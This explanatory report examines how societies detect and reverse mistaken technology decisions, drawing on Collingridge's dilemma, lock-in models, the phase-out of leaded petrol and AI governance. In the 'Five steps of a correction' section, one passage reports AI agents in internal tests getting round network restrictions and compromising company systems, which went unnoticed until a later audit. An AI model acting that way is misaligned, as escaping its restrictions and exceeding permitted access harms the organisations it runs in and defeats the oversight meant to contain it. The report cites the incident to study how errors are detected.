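# How Societies Correct Mistaken Decisions About High-Stakes Technology

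## What it means for a society to correct a technology decision

Early in a technology's life, governments, courts and companies decide what people may build, sell and use, knowing little about the consequences. Some of these decisions turn out to be mistaken, meaning that their makers would not have made them had they known what people learned later. Calling a decision mistaken does not blame its makers, who may have judged well on what they knew. A society corrects such a decision when someone finds the error and those in charge change course as a result, while the change can still do some good. Many groups do this work, including accident investigators, scientific agencies, parliaments and voters.

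### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know the harms are coming and still be able to change the technology, and that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. When a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

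Collingridge's example was the motor car, as retold in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996). In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the polluted air or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but change is hard because technologies grow to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. Collingridge called this entrenchment. A related term is lock-in, when leaving a path is so difficult or expensive that people stay on it even when they know a better one.

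*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, treats the dilemma as a real tension but far from a universal rule. A new technology may pose familiar risks, such as smoke and waste, that regulators already understand. Regulators have also done well where a small number of competent organisations run the dangerous facilities and can build in several layers of safety, as in civil aviation. Regulation is harder when the cause of harm is itself new, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the capability is diffuse and ill-defined.

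General-purpose AI fits the description of a diffuse capability rather closely. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so waiting for proof may leave society exposed, but acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. The warning about early action extends Collingridge's point from technologies to rules, which can also become difficult to change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals (2026)* adds what legal scholars call the pacing problem, which is that legal institutions are inherently unable to keep up with technical change. If lawmakers need several years to act, they may miss the period in which a technology is easy to steer, even when somebody has seen the harm in time.

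### Choosing what can be corrected

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights (2025)* points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. Most earlier attempts had tried to improve prediction, which he considered hopeless. He argued that people who decide about a new technology act in ignorance, because they cannot list everything that might happen, let alone assign probabilities to it. He advised them to assume that their decision may be wrong and to prefer options that make a wrong decision easy to discover and repair.

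An example with invented figures shows what he meant. A town expects its need for electricity to grow by 100 megawatts over ten years. It can sign a contract now for one large station at £100 million, or buy 10-megawatt units at £12 million each, ordering one a year as demand appears. If growth stops after four years, at 40 megawatts, the town will have spent £48 million on small units, £52 million less than it would have committed to the large station. If demand grows by the full 100 megawatts, the small units will cost £120 million, £20 million more than the station.

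| Measure | Collingridge's meaning | One large station | Small units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | How quickly and cheaply people can find a mistake and put it right | Low: the town learns of the error after committing all the money | High: every year's demand tests the plan |
| Control cost | The cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision | High: the town must buy its way out of the contract or run a station it does not need | Close to nothing: the town stops ordering |
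| Flexibility | How many options remain open | Few after signing | The town can switch to another source each year |
| Insensitivity to error | How little a mistake changes the final result | A wrong choice costs £52 million | A wrong choice costs £20 million |

Collingridge applied the same reasoning to system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for: a long wait between decision and operation, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Projects with these features may bring economies of scale if the decision is right, but the same features make a wrong decision slow and expensive to correct. When nobody can estimate the control cost beforehand, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the decision is reversed.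 He also called for continuous monitoring of a decision's effects to find errors. A later idea, planned adaptation, turns this monitoring into a commitment to re-examine a rule, with an organised effort to gather new evidence for the review.

Croy objects that correctability costs money and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. In the town's case, small units cost an extra £20 million if growth is full and save £52 million if it stalls, so they are the better bet on average only if the chance of a stall is above about 28 per cent. But estimating that chance requires a forecast, and Collingridge had ruled forecasts out. Croy notes that in 1908 nobody could have predicted air pollution or the cost of monitoring it. He adds that a pressing goal, such as a cure for AIDS, can justify a less flexible route.

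The objection refutes the claim that the more correctable option is always better, but it is weaker against a more modest version of that claim. The town only needs to know whether the chance of a stall is above or below 28 per cent, and that threshold falls as the possible loss grows. Croy reaches a similar position. He argues that most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late (people could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the car in 1908), and that a society developing several options should make sure some of them are correctable.

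"Control cost" here always means the cost of the remedy, although in one passage that Croy quotes, "control costs" means the cost of staying correctable. AI researchers also use "corrigibility" differently, to mean an AI system's acceptance of correction by people. A company could build a model that accepts every correction and still be unable to reverse its own decision to release it.

### Where the idea comes from

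Collingridge started from the ideas of the philosopher Karl Popper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and *The Poverty of Historicism* to the rise of fascism and the Second World War, which led Popper to try to explain the origins of totalitarianism. Popper favored piecemeal social engineering, which consists of limited reforms whose results people can watch and, if necessary, undo. He considered even opening a shop a small social experiment. He rejected utopian engineering, the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, partly because a government that changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused a failure. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, opens his chapter on Popper's proposal with the advice "to look out for our mistakes".

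In a 1959 essay on "muddling through", the American political scientist Charles Lindblom described political incrementalism. Policy moves in small steps from where it already stands, and the people it affects keep adjusting to one another, which prevents some of the worst errors of central planning. Collingridge went further in 1992 and wrote that learning by trial and error needs interest groups that share power, each with a veto. This condition is demanding, and the vetoes that let groups block a bad scheme also let them block its repeal.

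Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those people would gain real influence over more powerful interests. They add that his small steps are hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change that seem to call for fast, broad action. In his defense, they suggest that many small steps may add up to a transformation, but they concede that the tension remains.

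The historian Yuval Noah Harari has recently popularized the idea. In Big Think's short video lesson *Institutions’ Role in Governing AI*, he defines a self-correcting mechanism as one that lets a person, an animal or an institution identify and correct its own mistakes without relying on anything external. A child learns to walk mostly in this way, by falling and trying something else. Elections let a country do the same, because voters can try one party's policies and decide some years later that they chose badly. Harari also agrees with Collingridge about prediction. He argues that nobody can foresee how AI will develop over the coming decades, so societies need well-staffed institutions that spot and respond to dangers as they arise, more than they need rigid rules set in advance.

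The comparison with the child has limits. A child who falls feels the pain herself immediately, but those who decide about a technology may never meet the people it harms, and the harm may take twenty years to appear. Elections are held on a schedule and combine hundreds of decisions into one vote, so they can remove a government without changing a particular licence or ban. A self-correcting mechanism for a technology decision therefore has to be a standing arrangement by which an institution finds and corrects its own errors on that specific matter.

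### Allowing too much and forbidding too much

Lead is a case of allowing too much. In the 1930s, the findings of one man, Kehoe, became the basis for the limit on safe exposure, and the limit was wrong. Kehoe was the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment, and Collingridge used the term "Kehoe" problem for the general situation in which a few experts dominate a field and nobody is well placed to contradict them.

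The harm from a decision that forbids too much is harder to notice, because it consists of things that did not happen, such as a treatment that patients never received, and no incident report records them. Early in a technology's life, however, the benefits are usually easier to see than the harms. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the benefits of an innovation as concrete, immediate and easy for particular people to claim, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone. Societies may therefore find it easier to permit too much, and may be less likely to notice when a rule already in force forbids too much.

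People also disagree about which decisions were mistakes. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly, while the law review article counts it among the successes of risk management. By the article's figures, radiation from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island will cause no deaths, and the number for Fukushima in 2011 rounds to zero, although the evacuation there killed about fifty ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident in 1986, with about 4,000 later cancer deaths projected. The article estimates that respiratory illness from coal-fired electricity killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010. If those numbers are right, a country that rejected reactors and burned coal instead forbade too much.

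But the two assessments measure different things, because Collingridge asked how hard it would be to retreat from a reactor programme, while the article counts deaths. Someone can accept every figure in the article and still object to the expense, the waste or the remaining chance of a worse accident. Collingridge hoped that quarrelling experts could reach agreement by appealing to shared background values, but Genus and Stirling answer that people contest those values too. Every such argument also lacks a comparison, since nobody can observe what would have happened under the other decision.

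A bad result does not prove that somebody decided badly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a review of a decision about AI should ask whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. It notes that a surgeon judged only by deaths can improve his record by refusing the sickest patients. Reviewing how a decision was made is the right test for blame, but correction needs a different test, because a society may have excellent reasons to reverse a decision that was reasonable when officials made it. A society will reverse such decisions more readily if doing so is not treated as an admission of fault.

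### Five steps of a correction

Harari's definition puts finding and correcting a mistake side by side. A good deal can go wrong between them. The following division into five steps is this report's own scheme:

1. Someone detects the error.
2. The evidence reaches a person or body with the authority to act.
3. That authority can overcome those who gain from the status quo.
4. A workable alternative exists.
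5. The change comes before the damage is permanent.

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of work on national control over AI, gives a related list of five conditions under which institutions can learn: they recognise and keep knowledge, pass it on, protect those who challenge a decision, authorise a correction and preserve alternatives. The scheme here lists the resistance of those who benefit and the time limit separately. The time limit is central for Rosenbacke and colleagues, who count a power to intervene as control only while using it can still change the outcome.

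Detecting a mistake requires understanding a signal as well as receiving it. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a brief by a United Nations scientific panel, report that between May and July 2026 AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

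Evidence can then fail to reach anyone with the authority to act on it. Tran cites research on ethics staff in technology companies who see risks but have no power to decide and may suffer personally for speaking up. He also imagines two hospitals that have bought an AI system. In one, an oversight committee can order the system's suspension, but the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without it. In the other, switching to a different system would be easy, but no responsible body has to consider a complaint. Neither hospital can correct its mistake, because strength at one step does not make up for failure at another.

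Even an authority with good evidence meets opposition from firms and workers that depend on the existing arrangement. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, advocates of pollution control often lost their first one or two attempts but won later, as growing damage strengthened their case and engineers showed that cleaner methods worked. Bans also create groups that depend on them, such as the makers of an older product that a ban shields from competition.

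The alternative has to be kept available before anyone knows it will be needed. Tran considers a tested migration to another system, with money set aside and staff who still know how to run it, good evidence of a way out. A contract clause that permits termination is much weaker evidence. He also warns against treating every change of course as a correction, because a hospital may drop a system when its price goes up without learning anything about whether it worked.

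The other four steps are useful only if they happen in time. In pollution control, rules lag behind the damage and then catch up, but the law review article concedes that this counts as success only if nature does not collapse in the meantime. When a decision has irreversible consequences, people have to detect the error and act on it before those consequences set in, which may mean acting before any harm is evident.

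## Why early decisions become hard to undo

Societies often have little time to correct a mistaken decision, because changing course becomes harder once people have adopted a technology or a rule. Economists have described this process most precisely, for markets where two technologies compete. Political scientists and historians have found similar processes in governments and large organisations, where there may be less to counteract them.

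### A model of lock-in

The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the best one. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half do the reverse. Nobody knows the order in which they will arrive. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for later arrivals, perhaps because engineers learn from experience with it.

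Suppose half the population prefers technology A and half prefers B, each by 2 units of value, and each new adopter makes a technology worth 0.5 more to the next person. At first everyone follows their own taste, so the gap between A and B rises and falls at random. If A happens to get four adopters ahead, its lead is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2, which exactly cancels a newcomer's preference for B. If one more person adopts A, every later newcomer will choose A, even those who prefer B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a general formula for the lead beyond which this happens, which is the strength of the preference divided by the gain per adopter (here 2 ÷ 0.5, or four).

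| A's lead, in adopters | Chance that A takes the market | Subsidy per person that would bring every newcomer to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | More than 2 |
| 1 | 60% | More than 2.5 |
| 4 | 90% | More than 4 |
| 5 | Certain | More than 4.5 |
| 20 | Certain | More than 12 |
| 100 | Certain | More than 52 |

The chances in the table assume no subsidy, and that an indifferent newcomer follows her original taste. The first adopter's choice alone raises her technology's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, and the market locks after 25 adopters on average. The last column is a simple case of rising control cost. A subsidy of 5 would have been ample at the start, but once A leads by 20 it would change nobody's choice. A subsidy of 10 would at first win back only those who originally preferred B. That would reopen the contest, and if the subsidy lasted, A and B would be equally likely to take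 the market. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, drew the lesson for governments that small subsidies cannot revive an excluded technology, while large ones may drive out the dominant one.

Lock-in depends on a technology becoming more attractive as more people adopt it, and sometimes adoption makes it less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so it tends to share the market with other sources. Two technologies can also coexist if the gains from experience level off before either is far enough ahead to dominate.

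### Whether lock-in leaves people worse off

In the basic model, neither technology is better for everyone, so lock-in disappoints half the population without being a mistake for society as a whole. In Arthur's second example, society as a whole does lose. Everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 4, but A's value rises by 1 for every ten adopters, while B's rises by 3. Each newcomer picks A because it is worth more to them at the time. After a hundred people have adopted A, their total benefit is 1,450, compared with the 1,750 they would have gained if they had all adopted B.

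In 1995, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that someone who knew those numbers could make money by preventing the outcome. The owner of B could sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the loss from later ones, much as a landowner might offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new business district. The market stays on the worse path only if someone knows that B is better and fails to profit from it, while adopters know little beyond their own immediate payoff. Liebowitz and Margolis considered these conditions very restrictive.

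They also argued that economists were using "path dependence", the influence of past choices on present ones, for three different situations. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects, but the path is as good as any other. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time, and leaving the path may now cost more than it would gain. Spain's railway gauge may be an example. Puffert reports in *Path dependence* that the gauge has become more of a burden as Spain's economy has joined the rest of Europe's, but that an estimated conversion cost of $5 billion has ruled out a change. In third-degree path dependence, people know of a better path that is worth taking but still fail to take it. They said that only this last situation shows that markets fail, and they found no convincing documented case of it.

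Liebowitz and Margolis effectively challenged the favourite examples of lock-in. Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, yet VHS overtook it within months of launching there in 1977, mainly because VHS tapes ran longer. Reviewers found no consistent advantage in Betamax's picture. The economic historian Paul David had made the QWERTY keyboard famous as a case of lock-in, but Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout came from dubious experiments. The ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent, although Puffert also reports an expert's estimate of about 10 per cent. Either way, retraining typists would probably cost more than it saved.

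David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, answered that much of the scepticism was circular, because sceptics inferred that the existing path must be close to the best one from nobody having found it profitable to leave. He also asked why only those who doubt the market should bear the burden of proof. If theory gives no reason to expect the best outcome, he argued, the sceptics ought to show that the losses are small. This is a fair point, but it does not supply the missing cases.

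Puffert gives the example of British railways, which carried coal in tiny wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, long after larger ones had become practical. He cites the historian Peter Scott, who calculated that modern wagons and matching equipment would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent a year. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways to haul them at set rates or compensate their owners. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The change came only after the government nationalised both the coal industry and the railways. Puffert thinks the case appears to meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test for third-degree path dependence, but says this is not completely clear because Scott did not ask whether the gains would have covered the cost of changing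 the law.

Nuclear reactors are a more doubtful example. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that the light-water design dominates civilian nuclear power largely because the US Navy developed it early for submarines, and it was entrenched by the time its rivals were ready. Cowan thinks some of those rivals might have been superior with equal development. Liebowitz and Margolis object to such arguments because nobody can know what decades of work on a rival technology would have produced.

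They have the stronger argument about keyboards and video recorders. But their distinction between second- and third-degree cases is less useful for public decisions about technology than they suggest, because even a decision that was reasonable when it was made may be worth reversing. That depends on the cost of reversing it, and the coal wagons show that laws and ownership can create much of that cost.

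### Rules that create their own supporters

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the economists' argument to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He reserves the term "path dependence" for processes in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely. He illustrates it with an urn holding one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw is two in three. The proportion of red balls eventually settles at almost any value, and the early draws affect that value most.

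Pierson gives several reasons why early decisions are especially hard to undo in politics. Political action usually needs many people to move together, formal institutions are designed to resist change, and those who hold authority can use it to increase their own power. A policy can also create its own supporters. A subsidy, for example, helps an industry grow, which gives its owners and workers more money and votes with which to defend the subsidy. Potential competitors that never got started have no lobby. Liebowitz and Margolis cite the economist Oliver Williamson's observation that politicians may deliberately make a bargain hard to alter so that their successors will keep it.

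The market remedy is much weaker for laws. An investor who sees that B is the better technology can buy it and cut the price, but nobody can do the same with a better statute. Reformers have to build a coalition, often on behalf of people who don't yet know they would benefit. Bad laws can still change, since a policy also creates opponents. Pierson argues mainly that reversal gets harder over time, not that it becomes impossible.

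The historian Thomas Hughes studied electric power as a single system that included power companies, factories and banks as well as machines (*Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, 2020). He called the tendency of a large system to keep going in its existing direction technological momentum. A young system can still take many forms, but a mature one has engineers trained in its methods, lenders waiting for repayment and managers whose careers depend on its growth, and these people look for new uses for what they already have. Hughes did not mean that machines determine history. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), he argued that anyone who hopes to direct technological change must master its social, political and economic side as well as the engineering.

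Collingridge used the term "hedging circle" for one way that mistakes in such a system can stay hidden. Suppose, with invented figures, that an electricity company expects demand to grow by 7 per cent a year. It builds enough capacity for all of that growth, because a blackout would cost more than an idle power station. With capacity to spare, it lowers its prices and promotes electric heating, and demand grows by 6 per cent. The forecast looks nearly right, although demand might have grown by only 3 per cent if the company had built less. People looking for errors would find none, because the decision to build helped create the demand that seems to justify it.

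Genus and Stirling explain that he also thought competition could make a technology harder to redirect. Companies or countries that agree on what the future will look like compete to reach it first, and stop exploring alternatives. Experts whose employers are committed to the technology can make this worse, because they tend to be too optimistic and may escape outside criticism. Owners also have few occasions to reconsider a technology that is built in large units, which is one of his warning signs.

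### Leaded petrol

Most of these obstacles appear in the history of leaded petrol. The decision to add lead took almost a century to undo. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead prevented engine knock, the premature burning of fuel that wastes power and damages the engine. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Alcohol also prevented knock, but it had to make up a much larger share of the fuel, and no company could control it with a patent. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the lead additive.

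In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after making tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Several cities and states banned leaded gasoline. The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, suspended sales for it. Stopping would have been easiest then, since few cars yet depended on lead. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the harm would build up so slowly that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. A committee then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers, but its tests lasted only a few months, too short a time to detect harm that builds up over years. It found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research, and sales resumed in 1926.

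Industry paid for most of the later research, and Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, directed much of it. He found lead in people who lived far from traffic and concluded that the body absorbed and excreted it naturally. He put the threshold for harm to adults at about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. American health authorities now flag a child's blood lead level as high at 3.5 micrograms per decilitre. For about four decades, hardly anyone outside the industry had the measurements to contradict him.

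Kehoe's hold on the science weakened when Clair Patterson, a geochemist from outside Kehoe's field, made his own measurements. Patterson had used lead isotopes to date the Earth, and had built an exceptionally clean laboratory because stray lead kept spoiling his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Kehoe had mistaken a typical level for a natural one because the people he compared were all contaminated.

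Sales of leaded petrol continued despite better science, but the car and fuel industries then lost their common interest in it. To meet the exhaust limits that followed the Clean Air Act of 1970, carmakers turned to the catalytic converter, which lead ruins. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and it now wanted petrol without lead. Most new American cars from the 1975 model year needed unleaded fuel. Regulators had found a way around what Arthur would call the incumbent's advantage, because the country did not need to switch all at once. Filling stations sold both kinds of petrol, with a narrower nozzle for unleaded, so drivers of older cars could keep using leaded.

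The remaining disputes were about proof. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973, and Ethyl sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm. A national survey then found that Americans' average blood lead level had fallen by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline of lead in petrol. With that evidence, the agency cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by about nine-tenths at the start of 1986. A complete ban for road vehicles came in 1996, 71 years after the conference and 31 years after Patterson's paper.

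Elsewhere, the obstacles to ending leaded petrol were old refineries, a lack of information and the remaining sellers. More than a hundred countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme joined a campaign to end its use. Innospec, one of the last producers of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to charges that included bribing officials in Indonesia to keep up its sales. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021.

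The delay did great harm. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of about 2.6 points, or 824 million points in total. The United Nations Environment Programme credits the worldwide phase-out with preventing more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Both figures come from models that extrapolate from limited data, so they indicate the scale of the harm better than its exact size. Even if they are several times too high, the cost of new refinery equipment seems small compared with the harm.

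### Signs of entrenchment in AI

Data centres are the clearest source of entrenchment in AI. In 2026 the largest American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on buildings, chips and power supplies, much of it for AI. A large data centre has most of Collingridge's warning signs: it is a big unit, ties up a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure such as a high-capacity grid connection. If a government ordered a long halt to some kind of AI development, the owners would keep paying for equipment they could not fully use. That raises the control cost of correcting any decision that allowed too much.

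How long the effect will last is less clear. Puffert regards the durability of equipment as the least interesting cause of path dependence, because the effect ends when the equipment wears out. AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, so companies have to keep deciding to spend. The buildings and power lines last longer, but they can serve other kinds of computing. The investment probably commits its owners more firmly to very large-scale computing than to any particular model or training method.

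AI investment may also follow a hedging circle, in which companies overbuild because a shortage seems riskier than a surplus, and the extra capacity then creates the demand that seems to justify it. There is evidence for the first half. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that investing too little in AI was a much greater risk than investing too much, which is how Collingridge's electricity planners reasoned. The second half is still conjecture. Companies do add AI features to products that people already use, which increases usage even if nobody asked for the features, but many customers also seek out AI services and pay for them. A sustained rise in prices would help show how much of the demand is independent of the supply.

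The leading AI developers mostly train large neural networks with ever more computing power and compete on the performance and cost of the results. Most of the money goes to variations on this approach, though developers still explore alternatives. Governments compete too. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and American politicians often cite Chinese progress as a reason not to slow down. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real effects. A government that believes a rival will build a system regardless has little reason to consider whether to build it at all.

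Arthur's kind of lock-in, in which one product takes the whole market, has not happened among AI developers, since several still compete for the same customers. Pierson's mechanism is plausible but mostly untested. Towns that collect taxes from data centres and investors who own shares in AI companies have reasons to resist strict limits, but residents who object to the data centres' noise or electricity use may organise too, and nobody yet knows which side will grow faster. No one dominates the study of AI's risks as Kehoe dominated the study of lead, and researchers disagree about those risks in public. But outside researchers usually need a company's permission to examine the inner workings of its most capable models, whereas Patterson could collect his own samples.

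## The value of keeping a decision reversible

Croy complained that Collingridge gave no way to decide how much to spend on keeping a decision correctable. Economists had already worked out part of the answer. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in work published the same year, studied choices such as whether to build on wilderness. Nobody can restore the land after it is built on, but an owner who leaves it alone can still build next year. If people will later learn more about what the land is worth, an appraisal that ignores this undervalues leaving it alone. This holds even for a planner who is indifferent to risk, because the planner can use the new knowledge only if the choice is still open.

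### Quasi-option value

Keeping options open is worth more when people expect to learn something useful before they commit. This extra value is called quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a technology brings a net benefit X in each of two periods, and nobody knows X at the start. A planner who waits for one period and learns X will deploy the technology only if X is positive. The value of this plan is E[max(X, 0)], where E stands for the average over all possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. A planner who waits and learns nothing has to go by the average and gets max(E[X], 0). The difference is the quasi-option value:

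quasi-option value = E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

The value of keeping a decision reversible is never negative, because a planner who learns the truth can always ignore it. The value is zero if nothing the planner might learn would change the decision.

This example uses invented figures and no discounting. The technology has a 60% chance of yielding +10 a period and a 40% chance of yielding −10, so its average benefit is 2 a period.

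| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, irrevocably | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if it is good | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Deploy now, withdraw at cost c if it is bad | 2 | 6 − 0.4c | 8 − 0.4c |

A planner who ignored learning would value immediate deployment at 4 and waiting at 2, and would therefore deploy. Learning raises the value of waiting from 2 to 6, which makes waiting better than irrevocable deployment. The quasi-option value is this increase of 4.

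Economists who study investment use "option value" for a different quantity, popularized by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck in the 1990s. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has kept the option open, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of keeping it open when learning will follow. In the example, that net value is 2 (6 minus 4), because waiting gives up an average benefit of 2 in the first period. Anyone who cites an option value as a reason for delay should therefore say whether it already subtracts the benefit lost by waiting.

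### Deploying with a way back

People can also keep a choice open by deploying the technology so that they can withdraw it later. In the last row of the table, c is Collingridge's control cost. If the technology is good, society gains 10 in both periods. If it is bad, society loses 10 in the first period and then loses c by withdrawing it. The average is 8 − 0.4c, which is better than waiting when c is below 5. When c reaches 10, society loses as much by withdrawing the technology as by enduring another bad period, so the power to withdraw is worth nothing.

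The example so far assumes that people learn the truth after one period whether or not anyone uses the technology. But sometimes only use can reveal it, as when a rare side effect of a drug appears only after many people have taken it. Waiting is then worth 2 instead of 6, and reversible deployment is the best choice for any c below 10. Two people who agree on every probability and every harm can therefore reach opposite conclusions about delay if they disagree about whether the truth can be learned without using the technology.

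Waiting usually has some chance q, between zero and one, of revealing the truth. It is then worth 2 + 4q, so it is better than irrevocable deployment only if q is above one half. If society could deploy now and withdraw later at a loss of 8, waiting would be better only if q were above 70 per cent. Waiting is unlikely to reach either threshold if nobody does any research in the meantime.

The example also assumes that society survives a bad first period and can then choose again. If the harm ended all further choice, the last row of the table would not apply.

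### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

A government can usually deploy a general-purpose technology in some sectors and not others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. Every sector starts with an old technology, and the new one improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. After a disaster, each sector that uses the new technology has a fixed chance of being unable to switch back. Sectors that cannot switch back suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology is. For example, the paper suggests that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

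Society learns in this model simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. A sector should adopt it when

gain per year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The loss includes the old technology's future output as well as the continuing damage. The least dangerous sectors adopt first. Adoption is slow in the beginning and speeds up once people are fairly sure that there will be no disaster.

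Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial disaster probability of 20 per cent, an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming, and an even chance of being stuck with the technology. The probability of disaster then falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and about 3 per cent after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 0.6 percentage points a year more than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 1.8 points more.

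A better technology should sometimes spread more slowly, for two reasons. The possible damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and rapid growth puts most of the benefit in the distant future, so delaying a few years loses only a small part of the total. These reasons matter most when the damage would exceed the benefit. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

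The 40- and 60-year figures also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so that society gives up almost nothing by ignoring it in the early years. If it started out 50 per cent better and then improved at the slower of the two rates, about 12 per cent of sectors would adopt it immediately under the same formula, and all of them would within about 29 years. The case for gradual adoption still holds with this change, but the dates should not guide policy.

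Acemoglu and Lensman mention other factors that could change the result. Early use might teach people how to use the technology safely, which would favour experiments in a few sectors, or it might make a disaster more likely. Regulations that prevented misuse could justify faster adoption. But when the size of the damage is uncertain, even a small chance of very large damage lengthens the best delay.

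Without regulation, firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media company. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore would correct both errors, but a regulator would need detailed knowledge to set it. A single tax for all sectors can slow adoption but leave the order unchanged. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a rule that lets low-risk sectors choose when to adopt and makes high-risk sectors wait until a set date. They show that some version of this rule is always better than no regulation.

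### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning together. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad, and it cannot scale back down. Some evidence appears only as the technology grows, and some only with time. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure.

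Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the firm itself with only the evidence it has. The firm may go more slowly without penalty. It is keener to expand than society is, so if it stays below the cap, it probably has a reason for caution that society would share. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees a better worst case when the regulator does not know what the firm has learned. They also show that this is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have grounds to abandon later.

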